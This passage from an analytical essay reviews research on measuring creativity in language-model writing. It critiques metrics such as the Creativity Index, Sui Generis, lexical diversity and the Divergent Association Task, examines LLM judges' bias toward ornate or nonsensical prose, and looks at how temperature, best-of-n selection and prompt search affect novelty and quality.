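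The "creative" film plots are the 150 written by people, and the "uncreative" ones are the 150 written by models. Annotators preferred the human plot in 88 of 100 pairs, so the labels are mostly right. However, a program that only detected AI writing would also pass this test. A harder test would check whether the index scores the model's plot higher in the 12 pairs where annotators preferred it, or whether it ranks the human plots in the same order as readers do.

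The researchers also removed the synopses of well-known films from the human set to keep web copies from distorting the scores, but they acknowledge that this probably raised the human average. Invented names may have raised it further. One human plot includes a machine called the "Bad Luck Apparat", and every five-word sequence containing that name is likely to be new to the reference collection.

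In a smaller but more informative experiment in the same article, Li-Chun Lu and colleagues scored accounts of the same films from Wikipedia and two film-summary websites. The average Creativity Index was 0.72 for Wikipedia and 0.66 and 0.65 for the other two. The largest difference, 0.07, is more than a third of the gap between human and model plots. The accounts may have differed in length and detail, but the originality of the stories can't explain the difference.

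The solutions came from a dataset of practical problems that people must solve with whatever objects are at hand. The researchers selected 573 unconventional solutions, had language models write conventional problems and solutions for comparison, and rephrased both sets in a consistent style. Rephrasing removes most of what the index could detect. The similar scores therefore show that the index can't detect an unusual idea in ordinary instructions, but not that people with unusual ideas normally express them in ordinary language. The article presents its results as evidence against the assumption, in Crossley and colleagues' study of college essays, that more original essays contain more unique word sequences, but the students in that study had chosen their own words.

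Some of the labels are also doubtful. One solution labeled "creative" hides a dog's pill in a piece of bread. This is a familiar trick, but the instructions describe it in elaborate terms such as "medicated bread morsel" and "canine companion".

The research papers were submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and the researchers used acceptance as a proxy for creativity. To isolate reviewers' opinions of each paper's contribution, they compared 513 accepted papers with 513 rejected ones that had similar scores for soundness and presentation. But contribution includes importance as well as originality. In the groups for which the article gives scores, accepted papers scored only about a third of a point higher for contribution on a four-point scale. If the accepted papers were barely more original than the rejected ones, even a perfect measure of originality would hardly separate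 them.

Annotators who compared 30 random pairs from each of the three datasets agreed with the labels 73% of the time, so the differences weren't obvious to people either. The comparison of the three film accounts is therefore stronger evidence against the index as a measure of ideas than the identical scores for accepted and rejected papers.

### Repeated plots in different words

Xu and colleagues developed a score called Sui Generis to measure repetition in plots. They divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. From each earlier point in the story, a language model writes 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 checks whether anything like the segment happens in them. If a share p of the continuations echo it, the segment scores

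−log(p)

Ten echoes in 20 give a score of 0.69, and two give 2.30. The final score is an average over all the starting points, with more weight on continuations from near the beginning of the story, because an event that a model generates from only the first few lines must be very predictable.

The researchers tested 50 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same openings or prompts. The human stories scored significantly higher. The models also repeated each other. When the researchers scored 40 of Llama 3's stories against GPT-4's continuations instead of Llama 3's own, the averages rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, compared with a gap of more than six points between human and Llama 3 stories.

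The size of that gap is partly an artefact of the formula. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the highest published scores are 13.82, which suggests that the program replaces zero with one in a million. One echo in 20 gives a score of 3.00, so going from no echoes to one lowers a score by almost 11 points, while going from one to 20 lowers it by only three. The finding that human plots are less predictable to these models is therefore more reliable than any estimate of the difference.

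The study also tested whether counts of shared wording can reveal a shared plot. Four people judged whether 20 pairs of story segments contained similar events. N-gram diversity correlated with their judgements at only 0.23, compared with 0.50 for embeddings and 0.85 for GPT-4's answers. With only 20 pairs, the true correlation for n-gram diversity could be between about −0.2 and 0.6, but even the top of that range is well below GPT-4's result.

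In another test, Llama 3 paraphrased ten human stories without changing what happened in them. The stories' perplexity fell by 15% on average, while their Sui Generis scores fell by 4%. Both tests support the view that varied wording can hide repeated events. But Xu and colleagues didn't compare the lexical diversity of the human and model stories, so the study doesn't show whether the models' stories used a richer vocabulary despite their predictable plots.

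Models newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3 still tell similar stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum. They compared the models' stories with human stories of 200 to 300 words that had at least 100 upvotes. For each prompt, they chose human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the writers had little chance to influence one another.

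Annotators read a reference story and two others based on the same prompt, then chose which had the more similar narrative. They were told to ignore style, names and setting. Two people judged each of 100 sets and agreed on 86%. When the reference was by a model, they chose another model's story over a human one 91% of the time. Even when the reference was by a human, they chose a model's story over another human one 73% of the time, although there were only 11 such sets.

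To compare all the models, the researchers had GPT-5 summarise each story's theme, events and outcome, and then compared embeddings of the summaries. This method agreed with the annotators' choices 82% of the time. Across 53,240 sets, most models' stories were closer to a second story by the same model than to one from another source 80% to 90% of the time. Human stories were closer to a second human story only 30.8% of the time.

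A figure below 50% means that human stories resemble models' stories more than they resemble each other. This is expected if models write an average sort of story. Suppose that people each pick a random number from 0 to 100 and a model always outputs 50. In 62.5% of cases, the model's number will be closer to a given person's number than another person's number is. Similarly, a model's story can be fairly close to each human story while the model's own stories hardly differ from one another.

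D K and Hatzel found more support for this explanation when they used an LLM judge and kept only its most confident decisions. A second human story was the closer match 6.8% of the time when compared with stories from four leading models. The figure was 50.0% for three small OLMo models, perhaps because their stories were too unlike human writing to be close to any of it.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since each model supplied several stories while the human stories came from many authors, and one author's stories might also resemble each other. But this doesn't explain why stories from different models were so similar. Shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain it either, because the annotators had to ignore style and the main automatic method used summaries. The study didn't measure lexical diversity, so it can't show how varied the wording of these similar stories was.

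Sharing a prompt can also make answers look alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined earlier research that compared models' answers to one prompt with their answers to unrelated prompts. They attribute much of the apparent sameness to the shared prompt, but some of the effect remained. D K and Hatzel's main results avoid this problem because all three stories in a set answer the same prompt and people wrote some of them.

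The two studies disagree about whether better prompts make answers more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues report that prompting reliably increases measured diversity. D K and Hatzel showed models the earlier stories and asked for something as different as possible, but the new stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled human ones. Both findings could be right if such prompts change the wording or topic more than the plot.

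### Where lexical and semantic diversity disagree

Guo and colleagues measured three kinds of diversity in the output of six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Lexical diversity was the average of distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3. Syntactic diversity was how much the grammatical structures of sentences differed, and semantic diversity was the average distance between sentence embeddings. They pooled each model's answers to 10,000 prompts per task, so the scores measure across-input diversity. The table shows the range of scores across the models for three of the five tasks.

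| Task | Lexical: human | Lexical: models | Syntactic: human | Syntactic: models | Semantic: human | Semantic: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 59.0 | 61.8–65.6 | 46.3 | 33.9–56.9 | 47.3 | 43.9–46.7 |
| Dialogue | 40.3 | 40.7–50.5 | 72.0 | 60.2–69.9 | 44.4 | 45.3–46.7 |
| Stories | 59.0 | 52.3–56.9 | 65.4 | 52.6–58.1 | 44.9 | 41.9–43.9 |

In news summaries, every model used more varied words than the human writers but expressed less varied meanings. In dialogue, the models' words and meanings were both more varied than the humans', but their sentence structures were less varied. The human dialogues were written for people learning English, which helps explain their limited vocabulary.

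For stories, the models scored lower than people on all three measures, whereas in *SlopBench* every model exceeded the human average for lexical diversity. The difference may partly reflect how the studies measured variety: *SlopBench* measured it within single texts, while Guo and colleagues pooled thousands of them. A model that uses many different words in each story but reuses the same ones across stories could produce both results. The two studies also used different models and kinds of writing, which may also contribute to the difference.

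Model rankings also depend on the measure. For stories, Gemma 2 ranked second of six in lexical diversity but last in semantic diversity, while Falcon ranked fourth in lexical diversity and first in semantic diversity. The semantic scores differ by only about two points, so these rankings may not be very stable. Across the benchmark, lexical diversity correlated at −0.14 with semantic diversity and 0.13 with syntactic diversity, while syntactic and semantic diversity correlated at 0.55.

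The measures also responded differently to changes in the models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and often to match people's preferences, made the vocabulary of stories more varied but their sentence structures and meanings less varied. Larger models had higher lexical diversity but about the same semantic diversity. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, also increased lexical diversity but had no consistent effect on semantic diversity. D K and Hatzel similarly found that temperature had little effect on how alike the plots were, except in a model that had not yet been trained on people's preferences. A developer who tracked only lexical diversity would count all three changes as improvements.

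Semantic diversity doesn't directly measure original ideas either. Its scores here come from sentences, so a story that moves from a kitchen to a battlefield might score well even if its plot is a cliché.

### Working with a person or with AI

Long answers can also make a collaboration seem more creative than it is. In an experiment at Pennsylvania State University, 68 pairs of people worked together and 72 people each worked with an AI chatbot. *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, the study's preprint, describes it as pre-registered, with participants randomly assigned a human or AI partner. They thought of unusual uses for everyday objects and wrote short stories, taking turns with their partners so that each contributed about equally.

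Roger Beaty and Clin Lai, two of the researchers, told McAuliffe (2026) in *Q&A* that human pairs thought of about 10 uses per object and human-AI partnerships about 12. But the AI's ideas averaged about 13 words, while people's averaged three. If half of the 12 uses came from the AI, a typical list would contain about 96 words, more than three times the 30 in a human pair's list, but only 20% more ideas. A raw count of different words would therefore strongly favour the human-AI partnerships.

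The ideas from partnerships with AI also seemed more original, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for their length. The human pairs' ideas were further apart in meaning, and this distance grew more as the pairs kept working together. When the researchers pooled everyone's ideas, those from the partnerships with AI were much more alike.

Some of that similarity is unsurprising, since the 72 people all had a chatbot as their partner, while the 68 pairs included 136 different people. But people's own ideas were also less varied when they worked with the chatbot. Lai suggested that they may have been less engaged in the task.

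Both researchers describe the human pairs as the stronger creative partnership, but their main evidence is semantic diversity, which doesn't measure whether ideas are appropriate. A list of uses for a brick that included a doorstop, a planet and a lullaby would be very diverse, but only the doorstop would work.

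## Why human and model judges reward elaborate language

Vocabulary can affect an evaluation even when nobody measures it. A reader who takes elaborate language as a sign of creativity will give higher ratings to stories that contain more of it, and an LLM judge may do the same. Their ratings then have some of the same faults as a lexical richness score, even though they appear to be an independent check on it.

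### Stories from three words

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared 60 people with 60 language models on a task that psychologists use to test creativity. Each writer received three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and had to use them all in a creative story of at most five sentences. The instructions ruled out the obvious plot, in this case stamping and sending a letter. The words were closely related in two of the four sets and more distant in the other two, such as "gloom", "payment" and "exist".

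The people were fluent English speakers living in the UK, and the researchers excluded one for not following the instructions. The models ranged from a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well behind the best models. The researchers discarded stories with fewer than three or more than seven sentences, which left 431. They measured five properties:

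- Lexical diversity is the average of distinct-1 to distinct-5.
- Semantic diversity is how far a story's embedding lies from those of the other stories written for the same three words.
- Novelty is how much the spread of meaning among a story's main words differs from the average spread.
- Surprise is how much the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next.
- Complexity covers the number of different words, the length of words and sentences, readability, and the depth of grammatical structures.

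The novelty formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a story whose words are unusually close in meaning scores as novel, just like one whose words are unusually far apart.

The human stories scored higher on lexical diversity, semantic diversity, novelty and surprise. The models' stories were longer and more complex, with more unique words and a larger share of nouns and adjectives. They also shared stock phrases such as "in the heart of the", which appeared 33 times, while no five-word sequence appeared more than twice in the human stories. Length probably explains part of the gap in lexical diversity, because distinct-n falls as texts get longer.

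Three groups then rated the stories from 1 to 5. Two experts, both graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience, rated all 431. A group of 96 non-experts rated 273 of them, with five ratings per story. The LLM judges, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, rated every story. All three groups also guessed whether a person or a model had written each one.

| Quality | Experts: human | Experts: model | Non-experts: human | Non-experts: model | LLM judges: human | LLM judges: model |
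|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.41 | 4.26 |
| Originality | 3.96 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 3.47 | 2.33 | 4.22 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 1.68 | 2.21 | 2.96 | 2.01 | 3.74 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87 | 2.17 | 2.70 | 3.33 | 2.86 | 4.14 |

The experts preferred the human stories and both other groups preferred the models' stories on every quality. The LLM judges had the largest preference, at 1.85 points for creativity. Tutone and colleagues also found that an LLM judge favoured model-written stories, although their human readers considered the two kinds about equally creative.

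### The features behind the ratings

Ismayilzada and colleagues used six of their measures to predict the creativity ratings. Each coefficient below is the change in a group's ratings, in standard deviations, when one measure is one standard deviation higher and the other five stay the same. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
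| Number of different words | 0.03 | 0.37* | 0.42* |
| Lexical diversity | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Depth of sentence structure | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.56* | −0.32* | −0.58* |
| Novelty | −0.03 | −0.20* | −0.21* |
| Surprise | 0.09* | −0.08 | −0.08* |

The number of different words was the only measure clearly associated with higher ratings from non-experts and LLM judges. The researchers suggest that complexity may create "the illusion of being more creative to the untrained eye".

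The number of different words in a story rises with its length, so a judge who simply liked longer stories could produce the same coefficient. The count measures neither lexical diversity nor lexical rarity. Among the stories written for "gloom", "payment" and "exist", the experts' favourite human story, about a man who keeps despair away by buying a pint of ale, has 29 different words out of 33. Their least favourite model story, about an alchemist who copies out a spell for eternal life, has 54 out of 71. The model's story has nearly twice as many different words but a lower type–token ratio (0.76 against 0.88). It also contains an "ancient tome" and an "arcane incantation", but none of the six measures accounts for how rare those words are.

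The choice of measure may also have inflated the result. Several measures of vocabulary and readability were closely related, and the researchers kept the one that correlated most strongly with the creativity ratings. Raters may instead have been responding to long words or long sentences.

A more serious problem is that the analysis pools human and model stories without allowing for who wrote them. Based on the published test statistics, authorship alone explains about 66% of the variance in the LLM judges' creativity ratings, 47% for the experts and 38% for the non-experts. Even if the LLM judges liked the models' stories only for their faultless grammar, the number of different words would still predict their ratings, because the models' stories contain more different words. Analysing human and model stories separately would largely solve this problem.

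The agreement between the experts and the automatic measures has the same problem. It comes mostly from semantic diversity, since the experts' ratings had no clear relationship with novelty and only weak ones with surprise and lexical diversity. Semantic diversity compares a story with the others in the set, and the experts had read the whole set, while the average non-expert had rated about 14 stories. Experts could therefore have grown tired of repeated premises, such as a world where emotions or music are outlawed, that a non-expert might have seen only once.

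The experts may also have marked stories down because they recognised them as a model's work. They identified the author correctly 94% of the time, compared with 81% for non-experts and 71% for LLM judges. But the non-experts preferred the models' stories even when they recognised them, and some complained of "lots of pointless adjectives" when explaining how they spotted AI writing.

### Judges and nonsense

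Nonsense prose is a more direct test because its elaborate wording cannot be a sign of a good story. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes experiments by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He added references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon in later versions, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

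The most extreme versions made almost no sense. One included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. The article gives no average scores, so the size of the preference is unclear. The versions also differ in imagery, tone and grammar as well as vocabulary, so rare words may not be the only cause.

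After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig suspects that OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them, but it could also have learned about them from his article. Either way, later tests need new phrases, because a model that recognises the old ones might pass without better judgement.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in Heilig's experiment, doubts that people judge very differently from models. The experiment has no human comparison that could settle this. In Oppenheimer's experiments, complex wording lowered readers' opinion of an author's intelligence, but those texts still made sense.

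In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether judges notice when a story stops making sense. The judges were small open models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at several stages of training. Each judge compared 60 stories with copies whose words had been randomly shuffled, and picked the more creative text in each pair. The base models chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. The later versions of OLMo-2 chose it only 47% or 48% of the time, mostly because they answered "A" whichever text came first. One version of Zephyr preferred the scrambled text in 87% of pairs.

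When the researchers asked which text was "better" instead of "more creative", every judge chose the intact story in 88% to 100% of pairs. The researchers suggest that the Zephyr judge took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text had any value. The two texts contained the same words, so vocabulary can't explain its choices. Its failure is closer to that of the Creativity Index, which also rises when someone shuffles the words on a page.

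Even when asked which text was better, the judges preferred a story written for the right prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. They could recognise a jumble of words but often missed that a story didn't fit the prompt. These models have only 7 billion parameters, so larger judges may do better, though Heilig's results suggest that larger models can still fail when nonsense is written in a literary style.

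### Plainer words in famous passages

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, took the opposite approach and simplified the vocabulary of good prose, using passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. In the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, "spiteful" became "mean" and "venom" became "anger". Other versions removed imagery, flattened the rhythm, replaced the author's voice with neutral prose or broke up the sentences. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, rated every version out of 10 in five runs.

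Using plainer words lowered the scores by an average of 0.41 points, the smallest drop from any change. Removing imagery lowered them by 0.56 points, flattening the rhythm by 1.99, making the prose neutral by 2.34, and simplifying sentence structure by 2.78. In a single run with a second model, QwQ, plainer words lowered the scores by 0.40 points. In a related test, DeepSeek R1 rated news articles well below literary prose, even though the articles were the hardest texts to read by a standard formula. These results count against the idea that LLM judges always reward difficult language.

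But the passages had few rare words to begin with. Orwell and Morrison often write in plain words, and changing two adjectives or nouns is a much smaller edit than rewriting every sentence. DeepSeek R1 may also have recognised the passages, since it named the author or book for four of five literary passages in the related test. A judge that recognises *Beloved* may still score it highly after a word is replaced with a duller one. The originals scored 9 or 10, so rarer words could hardly have raised their scores.

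Moëll and Heilig could both be right, because rare words might raise the score of a bare three-sentence text but add little to prose that already has a strong voice and structure. Moëll and Heilig also tested different models, so the judges may differ.

Judges' explanations aren't enough to show why they reward elaborate language. DeepSeek R1's reasoning often praised "precise vocabulary", although using simpler words in the text hardly changed its scores. To find out what a judge responds to, researchers need to change the text and have the judge rate it again.

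### Separating vocabulary from length and authorship

Elaborate language often comes with greater length, which judges may also prefer. In the experiments by Nik Khah and Bahreini, training strengthened the judges' preference for longer stories when they were asked which was more creative. The fitted slopes give a story twice as long as another, and equally predictable, an extra 7 percentage points in the final OLMo-2 judge's choices and 14 in the final Zephyr judge's. When asked which story was better, Zephyr still favoured longer stories, but OLMo-2 favoured shorter ones.

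Model judges also favour model-written text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier evidence that LLM judges overrate text they find easy to predict. This bias could raise the score of a short story with simple words if it contains a model's familiar phrases. It would normally count against rare words, which are harder to predict. Some uncommon words, such as "Elara" in the lighthouse stories, are exceptions because models use them so often.

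The three preferences lead to different predictions about the same experiment:

| Comparison | Preference for length | Preference for model writing | Preference for rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same story, more sentences in equally plain words | Longer version wins | No difference | No difference |
| Same story and length, rarer words | No difference | Plainer version may win | Rarer version wins |
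| Human and model stories of equal length and vocabulary | No difference | Model's story wins | No difference |

A human editor could write the plain and rare-word versions to keep any model's style out of them. "The old man read the letter slowly" might become "The wizened man perused the missive slowly". Both sentences have seven words and describe the same event. Each rater should see only one version, since seeing both side by side would reveal the purpose of the test.

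A third version could use rare words that don't fit, such as "The vitreous man perused the isotope slowly". If a judge rates it as highly as the version with "wizened" and "missive", the judge is rewarding rarity alone. If only the fitting words raise the rating, the judge may be recognising better word choice.

The experiment wouldn't have to be large. About 120 stories, each in a plain and a rare-word version, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point rise in non-experts' ratings due to rare words. This assumes that ratings of the two versions have a correlation of 0.5 and that ratings vary as much as those collected by Ismayilzada and colleagues. At five ratings per version, the experiment would need about 1,200 ratings, fewer than the 1,365 they collected from non-experts.

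Existing corrections mostly deal with length and layout. The research group LMSYS (2024) gave the Chatbot Arena ranking (later LMArena) an optional correction for answer length and the use of headings, bold text and lists. It did not control for vocabulary. Evaluators could add vocabulary in the same way, but a statistical correction can't separate answers that readers chose because the unusual words were impressive from those they chose because the words were apt.

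LLM judges are also unreliable when texts are of similar length. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced 1,800 length-matched pairs of creative texts, each with a human preference. On average, LLM judges agreed with those preferences only 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Something other than length must cause most of the disagreement, but the result doesn't show that vocabulary is responsible.

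### Readers who like ornate prose

Readers who enjoy elaborate language aren't making a mistake. If a developer wants to write stories for the general public, the opinions of 96 ordinary readers may matter more than those of two graduate students. The students weren't professional authors, who might also have disagreed with them.

Ismayilzada and colleagues trust the experts partly because earlier research found expert ratings of creativity more reliable. Reliability here means agreement among raters, which doesn't establish that they are right. By that standard, the LLM judges would be the best of the three groups, with agreement coefficients of 0.86 to 0.94 for the four qualities, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts.

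An LLM judge has less reason than a human reader to reward ornate prose. A person's enjoyment can be the purpose of a story, but an LLM judge's score is useful only if it predicts what some group of people will think. In this study, the LLM judges preferred the models' stories, as the non-experts did, but their preference was about 50% stronger. The experts had the opposite preference, so the LLM judges would have been a poor substitute for them.

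## What happens when the score is pushed up

None of the writers in that comparison, human or machine, was trying to raise a lexical richness score. When someone does try, the result depends on how hard they try and on what the formula leaves out. An easy way to find those omissions is to look for text that scores well but obviously isn't creative.

### Random nouns and the Divergent Association Task

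Once someone has named ten unrelated nouns for the Divergent Association Task (DAT), the scoring program keeps the first seven valid ones, so a misspelling or two does no harm, and looks up an embedding for each. It then calculates a distance for each of the 21 possible pairs:

distance = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated words. The score is the average of the 21 distances. It can range from 0 to 200, but most scores fall between 60 and 110. Suppose unrelated nouns are 90 points apart and "cat" and "dog" are 20 apart. Seven unrelated nouns would score 90, and a list with "cat", "dog" and five unrelated nouns would score about 87.

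The DAT measures distance in meaning between words, not vocabulary size. People's scores are fairly stable across sittings and correlate with other tests of creative thinking. Researchers later gave the test to language models, and in one comparison GPT-4 outscored people.

In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, released between 2022 and 2025. They collected 500 lists from each model at each setting and compared them with two baselines. The first was 500 lists of ten nouns that a program drew at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database. The second was lists the same models produced when instructed instead to "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score".

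No model's average beat the random nouns at any setting. Most models scored higher when instructed to maximise the score than with the ordinary instruction. The article describes both the random nouns and the score-maximising instruction as baselines with no creative ability, which is true of the random nouns. But the other baseline is the same models with a different prompt, so it shows that a model can raise its score when the prompt names the test, not that something uncreative can win. Scores that can be raised this way are a problem for any benchmark described in the training data of the models it tests.

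The random draw also had an advantage because it could include many obscure technical terms. The DAT's instructions forbid specialised vocabulary, but the researchers removed only phrases, proper nouns and numerals from WordNet. Obscure words tend to score well under GloVe, the older embeddings that the DAT normally uses, because GloVe places rare words in unreliable positions. Nakajima and colleagues therefore switched to newer embeddings that are less sensitive to rarity. Assuming they used natural logarithms, their regression suggests that making the nouns ten times rarer would add about 3.5 points more under GloVe than under the new embeddings. Rarity may still have helped the random lists, since the new embeddings may not remove its effect entirely. A fairer baseline would draw only from common nouns.

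A random number generator that picks nouns would probably do well on the Divergent Association Task (DAT), because two nouns drawn at random are usually unrelated. People find it harder to name unrelated nouns, because someone who has just written "cat" tends to think of other animals and has to search further for something different. The DAT may measure that effort in people, but the generator scores well without it. So a high score doesn't show the same ability when something other than a person produces the words. The researchers' remedy is a version of the test that ties the nouns to a cue word.

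### Turning up the temperature

Developers who want more varied wording from a model can raise its temperature. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the pick:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

The program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 shift it toward the less likely ones. High temperatures cause trouble because a model's vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens. Suppose ten sensible tokens share 99.9% of the probability equally, and 100,000 senseless ones share the remaining 0.1%.

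| Temperature | Chance that the next token is senseless | Expected number in a 400-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost zero | almost zero |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.4% | 6 |
| 1.5 | 17.7% | 71 |

A reader wouldn't notice if the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.0, but raising it from 1.2 to 1.5 ruins the passage with senseless tokens. Most word measures would rise across the whole range. The senseless tokens rarely repeat and are mostly uncommon, so they raise both lexical diversity and lexical rarity. At a temperature of 1.5, about 62% of five-token sequences would contain at least one senseless token, and hardly any of those sequences would occur in a reference collection.

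Real models don't divide their probability so neatly, and developers often discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Min-p sampling, for example, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the example above, a fraction of one-twentieth would exclude every senseless token at all four temperatures.

In an early test on real text, published in 2024, Max Peeperkorn and colleagues examined whether temperature controls a model's creativity, as is often claimed. In stories by Llama 2, they found only a weak correlation between temperature and novelty, and a moderate one between temperature and incoherence. This suggests that the gain in novelty from raising the temperature does not justify the loss of coherence.

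The gain was also small in most newer experiments. When Nakajima and colleagues raised the temperature, DAT scores went up for some models and down for others. At a temperature of 1.5, a program could no longer reliably read the Llama 3.1 models' lists. In the version of the test with a cue word, 68 of GPT-4's 539 answers at that temperature were invalid.

*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) varied the temperature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, from 0.5 to 1.5. At low temperatures, its answers to the same prompt soon began to share long word sequences. Raising the temperature made the wording more varied but added little variety of meaning. Guo and colleagues reported the same pattern in larger models, and D K and Hatzel found it for plots.

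According to an LLM judge, the quality of Qwen3-1.7B's ordinary answers held up even at the higher temperatures. This is compatible with the table, whose results depend on how much probability the senseless tokens start with. If they share a millionth of the probability instead of a thousandth, the passage stays readable for longer. A developer therefore can't assume that a temperature safe for one model will be safe for another.

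### Essays written for a scoring program

People can also exploit a scoring formula, though the best-known demonstration involves grading student essays rather than measuring creativity. In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. A user enters up to three keywords, and BABEL produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of uncommon words. An essay on privacy began with the claim that "privateness" would never be "lauded, precarious, and decent". MY Access!, a commercial scoring program, gave it 5.4 out of 6.

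Scoring programs of that period relied heavily on features such as essay length and the length, rarity and variety of words. These features predict teachers' marks for ordinary essays because students who use such words well can usually also make an argument. BABEL's essays had these features but no argument. Building it didn't require access to the scoring formula, since anyone can guess that long words raise the score.

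In response, Aoife Cahill and colleagues described a detector in 2018 that lets e-rater, Educational Testing Service's scoring program, flag BABEL essays. This stops students from submitting BABEL's output, but it doesn't change why the essays scored well, and a different generator might get past it. Christoph Heilig suspects that OpenAI taught GPT to recognise his nonsense phrases, which would be a similar repair. A human reader is a more general defence. Educational Testing Service had a person mark each essay in its graduate admissions test alongside e-rater, so a nonsense essay had to score well with both.

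### Choosing among a model's answers

A developer can also generate several answers without changing the model and keep the one with the highest score. How much that helps depends on the correlation between the score and the target among answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues provide an estimate for n-gram novelty. They had Gemini 3 Flash rate the novelty of 58,090 answers from 1 to 5, and compared its ratings with the share of each answer's words that were not part of any long sequence found in the same model's ordinary answers. The Creativity Index calculates this share in the same way, but with a much larger reference collection.

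The correlation between n-gram novelty and Gemini's novelty ratings was 0.66 across all the answers, but only 0.32 among ten answers to the same prompt. N-gram novelty is therefore better for identifying which prompts and methods lead to unusual answers than for finding the most unusual answer in a batch. Under the assumptions used earlier, keeping the answer with the highest n-gram novelty out of ten would raise judged novelty by about 0.5 standard deviations, while keeping the one Gemini rated most novel would raise it by 1.5. Both measures are automatic and assess only novelty, so an answer can score highly on both and still be useless.

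N-gram novelty also neared its maximum once Gemini's rating reached 2 or 3 out of 5, so it could hardly distinguish a slightly unusual answer from a very unusual one. A developer who raises it from 0.98 to 0.99 learns little from the increase. Embedding distances kept rising across all five levels.

### Searching for prompts

A search over prompts applies more pressure, because each round builds on the best results so far. The method of Chen and colleagues, SEPO, looks for ten system prompts, which are standing instructions that shape how a model answers. It works as follows:

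1. A language model writes new system prompts by revising earlier ones.
2. The target model answers a few test questions under each new prompt.
3. An LLM judge scores the answers, and the program discards any prompt whose answers fall below a set quality.
4. Among the rest, the program picks the prompt that changes the model's word probabilities most, compared with the default prompt and with those already chosen.
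5. The search repeats until it has ten prompts. The model then answers each request under one of them, chosen at random.

The program never uses a word score, but answers that differ in probability also tend to differ in wording. The search raised n-gram diversity to about 0.9 or more (the maximum is 1) in 11 of 12 model-task combinations. The table gives Gemini's ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged over all 12 combinations.

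| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Ten system prompts, no search | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Ten system prompts from the search | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| Several answers in one reply, with probabilities | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |

The jump in novelty from 1.00 to 3.34 is large partly because the starting score was almost bound to be low. Gemini judged novelty by comparison with the model's ordinary answers, so further ordinary answers could hardly seem novel. Most of the improvement also came before the search, from using ten different prompts, which added 2.05 points of novelty and 1.03 of diversity but lowered quality by 0.22. The search then added much less, 0.29 points of novelty and 0.48 of diversity, and lowered quality by a similar amount, 0.20.

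Ranking methods by novelty can be misleading. Asking for several answers in one reply (the last row of the table) had the highest average novelty but the lowest quality. In one set of writing tasks, Qwen3-1.7B's answers under this method averaged 4.50 for novelty and 1.13 for quality, where 1 is the lowest possible rating. N-gram novelty would not have revealed the problem, because this method and SEPO both scored close to the maximum on that measure for most tasks.

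Chen and colleagues also tested what happens without protection for quality. They adapted GEPA, a rival prompt optimiser, to search for ten prompts at once, and varied the penalty for prompts that failed the quality checks. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on a set of open-ended requests:

| Penalty for low quality | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.69 | 4.69 | 4.18 |
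| 0.05 | 3.50 | 2.64 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.63 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| 0.2 | 3.86 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
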